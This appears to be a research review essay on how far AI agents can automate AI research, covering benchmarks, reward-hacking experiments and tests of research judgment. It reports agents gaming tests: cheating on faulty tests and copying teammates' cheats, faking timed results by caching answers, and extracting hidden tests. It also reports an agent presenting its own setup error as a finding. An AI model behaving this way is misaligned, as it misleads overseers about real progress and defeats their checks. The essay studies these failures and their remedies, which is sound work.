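Many long projects use agents that build on one another's work, so one agent's cheating can affect the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

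In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most, and come from several experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
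| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Some agents also cheated before they could see any teammate's work. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in this first round.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they can also copy a working method from the record. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled accepted, but in the experiments with automatic labels, most still copied it when it was labelled rejected.

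The effect on later problems was weaker when agents carried over less of the earlier work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

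The 94% figure doesn't measure the usual rate of cheating in agent teams, because most real tasks have an honest way to pass. Some don't, though, and OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

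### When the next round builds on the mistake

In ordinary work, people often discover a false success when they use the product. For example, a database query fails and a programmer fixes it. In self-improvement, the product helps make the next version and may even help test it, so a mistake that passes the test can affect everything that follows.

The C compiler shows how this can block progress. Once the harness had saved a table that scored 97%, a real compiler could replace it only by scoring higher. The agent's real compiler, at 53%, was a much better starting point for further work, but a harness that selects only by the visible score would not return to it.

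False successes also accumulate. If 16% of accepted improvements were false, as in METR's long runs, and each was independent of the others, the chance that ten accepted improvements were all genuine would be 0.84^10, or about 17%.

An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench is closer to AI research. Agents had to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics chip. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was how fast a whole model trained using it. In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 percentage points after ten steps to 58 after a hundred. The agents seem to have found most of the real gains early and then increasingly found gains that improved only the visible score.

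Not all of this was cheating. A kernel can be genuinely faster without speeding up training if the delay is elsewhere. But a company that relied on the visible score would wrongly think it had made its next model cheaper to train.

Mistakes can also carry over into the next round through training, because a model rewarded for passing flawed tests can learn to exploit the flaws. InternetUA reports that in an August 2026 study by Anthropic, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

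Some false gains do become obvious. If a new kernel doesn't speed up training, the next full training run will take as long as the last one. The damage depends on how much work the laboratory has built on the false result by then. A false gain in something like research skill could go undetected for longer, because there may be no equally clear way to measure it.

### How far the remedies help

Hidden tests are probably the most useful remedy, provided the harness uses them to decide what to keep. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used hidden scores to decide which changes to an agent to keep, and the agent's rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%. But the tests have to stay hidden, and GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about some of METR's.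 Even without a leak, repeatedly choosing among many versions by the same hidden score gradually favours versions that happen to suit those tests, so a long project would need new tests from time to time.

Showing the agent more tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25.

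A separate AI reviewer can catch most obvious cheating. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) likewise found that a judging model was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. Its tasks differ from SpecBench's, which may explain why the two papers' results seem to conflict. EvilGenie uses self-contained programming problems, where a reviewer can easily spot an answer written directly into the code. A large program whose parts don't work together may contain no suspicious code.

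Catching a cheat is also not enough if other agents can still see it. A third of the agents in the reviewer experiment cheated after seeing the rejected work. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the shared record would help.

Asking agents to review their own work gave mixed results. In the GPU study, agents checked for signs of reward hacking whenever they reached a new best score. Their rate of false gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

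Human reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, but they are slow and can be inconsistent. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had once accepted. Reviewers can also miss the same problems as the tests they rely on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, it scored 97.8% on the visible tests but 83.3% on the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so neither the agent nor its supervisors had seen the problem.

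Repeated runs help separate real gains from luck, but they don't expose a shortcut that passes the test every time. The lookup table would score 97% on the visible tests on every run. Changing the conditions between runs can reveal more, as it did when peralice told Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark.

Warnings from honest agents take little effort and can work well if they come early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater in an unlabelled record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning in the team chat, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. But in another experiment, after the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

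## AI research tasks with a fixed goal

Most of the evidence so far comes from software and mathematics, but researchers have also built tests from AI research tasks. People choose the goal and the scoring method, and the agent has to raise the score within a budget. These tests vary widely in how much the agent must work out for itself, from rerunning someone else's experiment in the easiest to coming up with a new training method in the hardest.

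### From rerunning a paper to speeding up training

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. An agent that couldn't do this would be of little use for original research. But in these tasks, someone else has already designed the experiment and published the right answer, and reproducing the results doesn't show that the paper's conclusions are sound.

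Anthropic's speed task leaves more to the agent, which has to find the speedups itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached a 52x speedup, or nearly six doublings. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach 4x, or two doublings. Anthropic calls the model's result superhuman, and it clearly is compared with what a person can do in a working day. But a person with a week would presumably get well past 4x, and longer comparisons are scarce. METR (2026) points out that most benchmarks of this kind have either no human comparison or only a score after 8 or 40 hours.

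The size of a speedup also depends on how slow the code was at the start. AI companies have already heavily optimised their own training methods, and METR thinks it plausible that agents could solve many "toy" problems well without being able to improve those methods.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, starts from better code. Prime Intellect ran agents on a version scored by the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a set error. The agents started from 3,290 steps. The latest claimed record is 2,600, only 21% fewer, so even matching it would be a small gain next to a 52-fold speedup. GPT-5.5 got down to 3,234 steps, 8% of the way to the record, and ranked 18th of 20 entries. The entry just above it got 28% of the way, so stronger models evidently went further.

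In METR's pilot experiment, people used Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to speed up a fine-tuning script. The 1.8-fold gain it found isn't comparable to Anthropic's 52x, because it measures how many hours of active human work the newer model saved, not how much faster the code ran. Everyone in the pilot had an agent, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

### Where agents lose progress

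A final score doesn't show which part of the research went wrong. To find out, *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks from AutoLab, the benchmark of long optimisation tasks. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor solution. The agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it, and a verifier scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. Fifteen tasks involve making systems more efficient, ten are puzzles, seven involve developing models and four involve writing GPU code. Every model tried every task three times, which made 756 runs and cost about $100,000.

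Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average score of 0.739. The weakest model scored 0.237 lower on average, but only 0.122 lower when Li and colleagues counted the best of three attempts. So weaker models can often find a good solution, but less reliably.

Li and colleagues split the research loop into three parts and calculated a score for each from the recorded results, without a judging model:

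- *Solution framing* measures how good the agent's best version was and how early it appeared.
- *Execution* measures how often a change produced something that ran and gave correct results.
- *Feedback control* measures whether the agent kept its best version and recovered when a change made things worse.

Execution was high for all seven models, from 0.88 to 0.97. Framing ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 and feedback control from 0.77 to 0.93. These are different scales, so 0.6 for framing is not necessarily worse than 0.8 for feedback control, and comparing types of task is more informative. On GPU code, agents had trouble finding good ideas and making them work (0.37 for framing, 0.85 for execution), but they rarely lost an improvement once they had it. In model development, nearly every change ran (0.985 for execution), but feedback control was the worst of any type of task (0.74). Noise in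 training results may be part of the reason.

Some of the losses look easy to repair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended its runs with only about 80% of the best score it had reached, and a harness that saves the best version would prevent that. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly stopped too soon. Its first tested version scored 84% of its eventual best, and it closed only a sixth of the remaining gap to full marks over two or three tested versions. Opus 4.7 started at 53% of its eventual best but tested nearly twelve versions and closed about half of the remaining gap. A lack of good ideas, as on the GPU tasks, would be harder for a harness to fix.

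Li and colleagues tested whether agents learn from their own experiments by interrupting runs about halfway. The agent then either continued as before or kept its current program but lost the conversation, its notes and the comments in its code. Six of the seven models produced a better next version when they kept this history, with gains from 0.04 for Opus 4.7 to 0.15 for LongCat-2.0. Opus 4.7, the stronger model, may gain less because it can find a good next step without the history.

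Lessons from one task helped less reliably with another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 when it could read lessons it had written after an earlier task, while Opus 4.7's barely changed and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly. On one task, Opus 4.7 spent six rounds trying to store answers for reuse, as it had in the earlier task, although the new inputs rarely repeated. Gemini had learned to fake results. On a task about computing a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of some data), it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score appeared to rise by 0.62, but the hashing was no faster.

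Li and colleagues finished their runs in July 2026, and several stronger models have come out since, so the individual weaknesses may be out of date. Most of the newer evidence also fits their finding that agents can execute almost any change they think of, but vary much more in what they think of and what they do with the result.

### Training another model

Improving a model is closer to self-improvement than making a program faster is. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one GPU to train a small base model, which has learned only to predict text, for a particular benchmark, such as one on programming or medical questions. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used four base models and seven benchmarks. The base models scored 7.5 overall, and the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1. GPT-5.4, working from a command line, raised the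 base models' score to 23.2, closing a little over a third of the gap.

The comparison with the developers is unfair to both sides. The developers had much more time and computing power, but they had to make a model that was good at many things, while the agent could concentrate on one benchmark. The agent sometimes made quite basic mistakes, such as combining training examples into longer sequences incorrectly or formatting conversations in a way the model did not expect.

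Yu and colleagues then gave the agent scripts and written procedures based on the experience of human engineers, which raised GPT-5.4's score to 26.9 and that of a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 12.1 to 19.6. On one of the base models, removing the training scripts lowered the score from 32.6 to 20.2, below the 26.7 the agent had scored with no help. Progress was slow even with all of this help. In one set of experiments, the agent sent trained versions for testing 111 times and kept seven improvements.

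For newer models, the best public evidence is Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, which the company last updated in October 2026. It has four tasks, and each of 27 models works in a loop until its time runs out:

| Task | Budget | Starting point | Reference | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 24 hours, one GPU | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.244, a published compressor | 1.251, Claude Fable 5.2 |
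| Train a small language model | 24 hours, one GPU | 1.370 bits per byte | 0.850, a model published in 2019 | 0.823, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Improve the harness of a judging model | 12 hours, no GPU | 50% agreement with people | 93.6%, agreement between two people | 81.5%, GPT-6 Sol |
| Train a model for financial tasks | 30 hours, 16 GPUs | 35.4% correct | 59.4%, another company's model | 44.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

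Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to store each byte of text, so lower is better. Vals AI converts each result to a scale where the starting point is 0, the reference is 0.5 and a theoretical best is 1. Fable 5.2 averages about 0.38 over the four tasks, and its runs cost about $1,500 in total. The final scoring makes some kinds of cheating harder. For the language-model task, for example, Vals AI retrains the submitted program from scratch and tests it on text the agent has never seen.

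Three models beat the reference on the language-model task, but that reference is seven years old, and the strongest agents built their models mainly from components that are now standard. The result shows that these agents can choose and combine known techniques well in a day, which is a large part of everyday machine-learning work. Running more experiments did not guarantee a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 114 trials and finished behind most other models, while Claude Fable 5.1 ran 47 and almost matched the reference.

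The models did much worse on the financial task. Only seven of the 27 submitted anything better than the model they had been given, and 18 submitted something worse. Claude Opus 5 succeeded by noticing that the original model left out a required piece of information in about 84% of its early attempts to use one tool, and training it on examples of the correct behaviour. Its final version scored 42.2%. Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original model with better instructions, which brought it to 40%. It was evidently right to reject its own versions, and most of the other models would have done better to do the same.

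OpenAI has its own internal measure, also called an RSI Index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The Decoder reports that the tasks come from real AI research and include debugging research systems, optimising GPU code and training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score therefore cannot be read as a pass rate, much less as a measure of how close the model is to recursive self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on Vals AI's index, at 0.24, while GPT-5.5 scored between 0.16 and 0.17. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no GPT-5.6 model reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

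### Choosing the next experiment

Agents that chose experiments well would ease the shortage of computing power that Erdil and other critics point to. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended tasks meant to represent research at the leading AI companies.

The model being tested acts as the researcher. It designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so skill at programming gives no advantage. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. To set the human standard, Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best attempt on each.

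Sherburn scores researchers by how much computing power they save compared with an expert. A researcher who reaches the expert's result with half as much computing power, counting experiments run one after another, has a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to reach a result that took an expert 40. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its saving in computing power could be slight, but its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

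TasteVal shows that on small problems with a score, agents can already get more out of each hour of computing than at least some experts can. This is a real problem for critics who think only people choose experiments well. It doesn't refute Redwood Research's view that agents are years from matching the best researchers on expensive experiments, because 40 GPU-hours is tiny next to a full training run, and the best of two or three recruited experts may not be among the best researchers in the field.

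How fast this ability is growing depends on the unit, as Lewis's criticism of capability measures would suggest. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends could be right. If doubling the computing power adds two points to a score at first but only one point near the expert's level, an agent that gains two points saves half of its computing in the first range and three-quarters in the second. Steady progress in scores would then produce faster growth in the multiplier as agents approached human level. The saving in computing is the more relevant figure for a laboratory short of chips, but its faster growth is weak evidence that the models' judgment has started to improve faster.

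### A research problem in AI safety

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents ran a whole research project, with a score that people had set. The project addressed the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves, using judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers can study a small version of the problem by training a strong model on a weak model's answers and measuring how much better it performs than the weak model.

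Anthropic scored each method by how much of a performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A method that recovered 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

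Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. Working in parallel, the agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings, and tried again, for a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers each worked a forty-hour week, the agents spent about ten times as many hours. That difference is a minor objection because agents' hours are cheap, at about $22 each, and less scarce than researchers' hours.

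The agents designed every experiment and decided which results to pursue, so the project tested much more than the ability to follow a plan. The 97% result is close to the highest useful score, because the strong model did nearly as well as it would have if its teacher had made no mistakes.

A week is very little time for two people to work on an open research problem, though, so 23% is a low baseline. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which gave the agents a number to improve from the first day. Most importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Choosing among many methods by the same score may have favoured those that happened to suit the smaller models. The research was meant to find out how to supervise stronger models, so a method that works only on small ones leaves much of that problem unsolved, even if it scores well.

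### Matching a published invention

InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research institute Epoch AI, holds agents to a much higher standard, set by human researchers. It tests whether agents can discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results. The technique for this first version was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could use any method that brought a similar improvement. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

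Agents did more than four times as well as two researchers in one experiment and less than a sixth as well as the idea in a published paper in the other. The different human standards explain at least part of this gap. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week. Owen and Bye compared theirs with an idea that worked well enough to publish, and nobody knows how many other ideas researchers tried and dropped. Most human researchers with the same budget might also have fallen far short of the published result. But a company would adopt the rare successes, and people will still have to produce those if agents can't.

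One technique is too small a sample to show how often agents would fail in this way, but other studies suggest that agents seldom invent methods. Li and colleagues examined each model's best solution on each of their 36 tasks and judged only three of the 252 to be new approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 first sorted the solutions into categories, and the researchers then checked every candidate for novelty themselves. Most of the progress came from adapting and combining established techniques. On another benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, most agents did not modify the core learning algorithm, according to Huxiu.

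Low novelty is not always a failing. If a standard technique makes a program ten times faster, using it is better than inventing something else, and Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly through such work. The agents' results on InnovationEval are harder to excuse this way, because a better method existed and the agents didn't find anything close to it.

### What people settle beforehand

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that agents can carry out research. Agents can write the code, run experiments for a day or more, and adjust their plans to the results, often for a few hundred dollars. Kirgis and colleagues found the same in their shadow evaluations.

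People did part of the research before any of the scored tests began. They picked a problem on which progress was possible, chose a number to measure that progress, and made the experiments small enough to repeat many times. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues more generally that such evaluations cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Longer or harder tasks would have the same limit, because someone has to define the score before a test can be scored automatically.

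Vals AI's results suggest that agents do worse when they have to supply even a little of the measurement themselves. On the compression and language-model tasks, agents could check their progress in nearly the same way as the final test would, and the best scores were 0.50 and 0.54. They had much less information for checking their progress on the other two tasks. For the judging harness, they saw only an overall score on 12 practice apps, and the best score was 0.23. For the financial model, they had 27 sample questions, and the best score was 0.35. Some of the difference could come from the references, which are more demanding for some tasks than for others.

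The records of individual runs, however, suggest that the difficulty was in measuring improvement. On the harness task, GPT-6 Astra chose a version that looked better in development but did poorly on new apps. On the financial task, its training improved results on narrow exercises in arithmetic and modelling but raised the final score only from 35.38% to 35.46%. Qwen 3.8 Max handled this difficulty better on the harness task. After finding that identical harnesses could get different scores, it began submitting unchanged copies alongside its new versions to measure the noise, and it rejected several changes that had at first looked like improvements.

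## Research work without a clear test of success

Most research has no clear test of success, so someone has to judge whether a question is worth asking, whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug, and whether a failing project deserves another month. If agents' skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to these decisions, it does much less to support the case for recursive self-improvement.

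METR's original time-horizon tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", as the newsletter Understanding AI puts it. Real tasks can have some of these properties without the others. An engineer who doesn't know why a program crashes has a poorly defined problem, but can verify a fix by running the program again. A researcher choosing between two written proposals has a well-defined task, but nobody can verify the choice without carrying out both projects. People call both tasks "open-ended", but there is much stronger evidence that agents can find the cause of a crash than that they can pick the better proposal.

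### Why a gap is likely

Companies have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a simple version, each attempt changes the model's weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × (the change in weights that would make this attempt more likely)

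If every attempt earns the same reward, the first bracket is zero and the model learns nothing. If the rewards depend mostly on luck, the changes point in random directions and largely cancel out.

This makes the method harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the choice of a research direction as an example. Suppose good directions lead to a useful result 30% of the time and mediocre ones 20% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference reliably would take about 290 finished projects of each kind. If the projects were one-minute software tests, all 580 could be run one after another in under ten hours, but if each took six months, they would take nearly six years even in a laboratory that could run fifty at once.

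A research project's result doesn't show which decision was responsible for it. A project can fail because the idea was wrong, the code had a bug or the model was too small to benefit. Rewarding a successful project also rewards the bad decisions made along the way.

A company can avoid the wait by training its model on a faster substitute, such as ratings from experts or from another model. The model being trained then learns to produce work that gets high ratings, which helps only to the extent that the ratings are right.

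The gap could still turn out to be small, because an agent that has learned to read error messages carefully and notice suspicious numbers can use those habits in any experiment. Researchers need to measure how far such skills carry over.

### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI progress for acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well they predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Overall, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and a shallower one for other models. Reasoning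 models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

All three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted both fields, and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. This warning reflects the limits of what Epoch AI measured and is not evidence that progress on other tasks has been slower.

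On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Progress followed a single straight line. These tasks have a score, so a lack of clear feedback can't explain why progress didn't speed up. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, some of the gains from that training failed to carry over even to another kind of programming task, so it is less safe to assume that they carry over to choosing research directions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

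### METR's judgment tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included judgment tasks related to automating AI research. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations matters more to self-improvement than most skills, because an evaluation is itself a test of success. An agent that could design good ones could turn a vague research goal into a checkable task and apply the skills it already has to that task.

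METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. These findings can both be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use. For example, a proposal might be sensible and workable but measure something that existing tests already cover. If so, agents have improved a lot in a year, but their designs have not yet saved METR any work.

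A mediocre evaluation may also be less valuable than mediocre code, which a programmer can often repair. A laboratory that uses a mediocre evaluation to select its next model may keep the wrong one without noticing.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar task in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). One of the five tasks in that assessment used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments.

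Some questions in AI research depend on philosophical arguments that no quick experiment can settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of finding out whether a model is being deceptive. Researchers must decide what the model believes and intends, which is partly a conceptual problem. But someone can be bad at judging philosophical arguments and still be good at improving a training method, so this result is more relevant to AI safety research than to capabilities research.

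Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One likely reason is that experts have to score the work, which limits how many attempts METR can collect and adds noise to the results because experts score inconsistently.

### Choosing between proposals

Baig and colleagues measured research judgment more directly by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence.

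Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from near chance to about 70%.

The 77% figure is rather low for pairs selected because researchers felt sure about them, and agreement on ordinary proposals would presumably be lower. The answers also show which projects researchers prefer, not which ones succeed. A model whose answers differed from theirs could be right, although their preferences are probably the best guide available before the work begins.

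Fable 5's result looks worse than the results on TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as an expert to reach the same score. The comparison involves different models and different kinds of choice. On TasteVal, the researcher gets a score after every experiment and can change course. Someone picking a proposal has to decide before getting any feedback, as a company does whenever a project is too expensive to try first.

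### A research institute's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also tested six leading models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. The tasks fell into five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects, and were marked by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

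That does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time, and would need a 93% chance on each to have roughly even odds of doing so. In practice, the requirements also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

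In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A mistake like this can occur without crashing a program, so catching it required someone to ask whether a surprising result came from the models or from the set-up. This is one of the most common questions in experimental research.

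The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up an unstated pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it put far too much information in its chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a new round with six models. None met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's own capabilities index. A model can therefore lead on an index that combines many benchmarks and still produce work that a small research organisation would send back.

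Employees' first drafts also get sent back, though, and a draft that needs an hour of corrections can save a day of work. The average score may also understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. Developing a leading AI model also differs from this work because agents can more often test their ideas by running code.

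AI companies see a similar gap in their own work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks set by employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite. Naam calculates a 33-fold gap between benchmark trends and OpenAI's internal work.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmarks by a constant year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. If so, the lag is growing, and benchmark trends are a poor guide to when agents will be able to do the real work. This evidence covers only four months, however, and the benchmark figures are estimates converted from another index.

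### Signs that judgment is improving

The most direct evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic, which studied its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. The researchers were investigating problems such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

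Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researcher. For example, a researcher might pick a good next step 80% of the time and a model 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. The model would then have the better suggestion in 60% of the cases where the researcher was wrong. Across all decisions, however, the model would be better in 12% of cases and the researcher in 32%. Anthropic says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison and uses the human choice as a baseline for comparing models over time.

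The test is more convincing as a measure of progress. The researchers' choices stayed the same while the models' score rose by 13 points, slightly more than chance would normally produce with 129 cases. The judge could still have affected the result. It had a record of what followed from the researcher's choice but had to predict what would have followed from the model's. It is also a version of Claude, so it may be biased toward suggestions like its own.

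These decisions are also much smaller than choosing a research programme. Someone who suspects the wrong cause of a crash usually finds out within hours. The test is good evidence that models are getting better at deciding what to try next during an investigation, but weaker evidence about which investigations they would start.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at its employees' programming tasks. On the most open-ended ones, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A judging model counted a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

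In one example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and replaced two or three days of human work.

The incident shows skill at an unclear problem, but success was easy to check, since the jobs either crashed or ran. If many of the other tasks were similar, the rise to 76% shows mainly that agents no longer need anyone to specify the method, though they may still need a goal they can check. The measure could also miss mistakes that users didn't notice. Nobody would have corrected GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, for instance, if they had believed its finding.

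Anthropic acknowledges that the mix of tasks also changes over time. The figures would understate Claude's progress if engineers gave it harder problems as they came to trust it, and overstate that progress if they learned which problems to keep for themselves.

### Judgment as a skill that arrives late

Anthropic suggests that models will eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes, and recent results fit this fairly well. In a year, METR's verdict on evaluation design went from clearly inadequate to borderline, and the next-step scores rose within five months. Judgment could also improve even if coding skill alone contributes little, because companies can train models on expert ratings, records of past research or many small projects with quick results.

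But there is better data on what makes jokes funny than on which research projects are worth pursuing. People have written a great deal about humour, and a reader can tell at once whether an explanation works. Researchers rarely publish the projects they decided against, and almost nobody finds out what those projects would have achieved. A model can therefore learn from papers what successful research looks like without learning to predict which projects will succeed.

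Research judgment may also be several skills that improve at different speeds. The evidence that agents have good judgment is strongest for decisions whose results come back quickly, such as the next step in debugging or the next small experiment. It is weaker for recognising a flawed result when every program has run without error, and weakest for choosing between projects. Agents could therefore become better than most researchers at running an investigation while remaining unreliable at choosing which one a company should fund.

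### How much judgment research needs

Another reply is that research needs little judgment of this kind, so people can keep supplying it. Anthropic holds that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets the results. One Anthropic employee says that people now come up with the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

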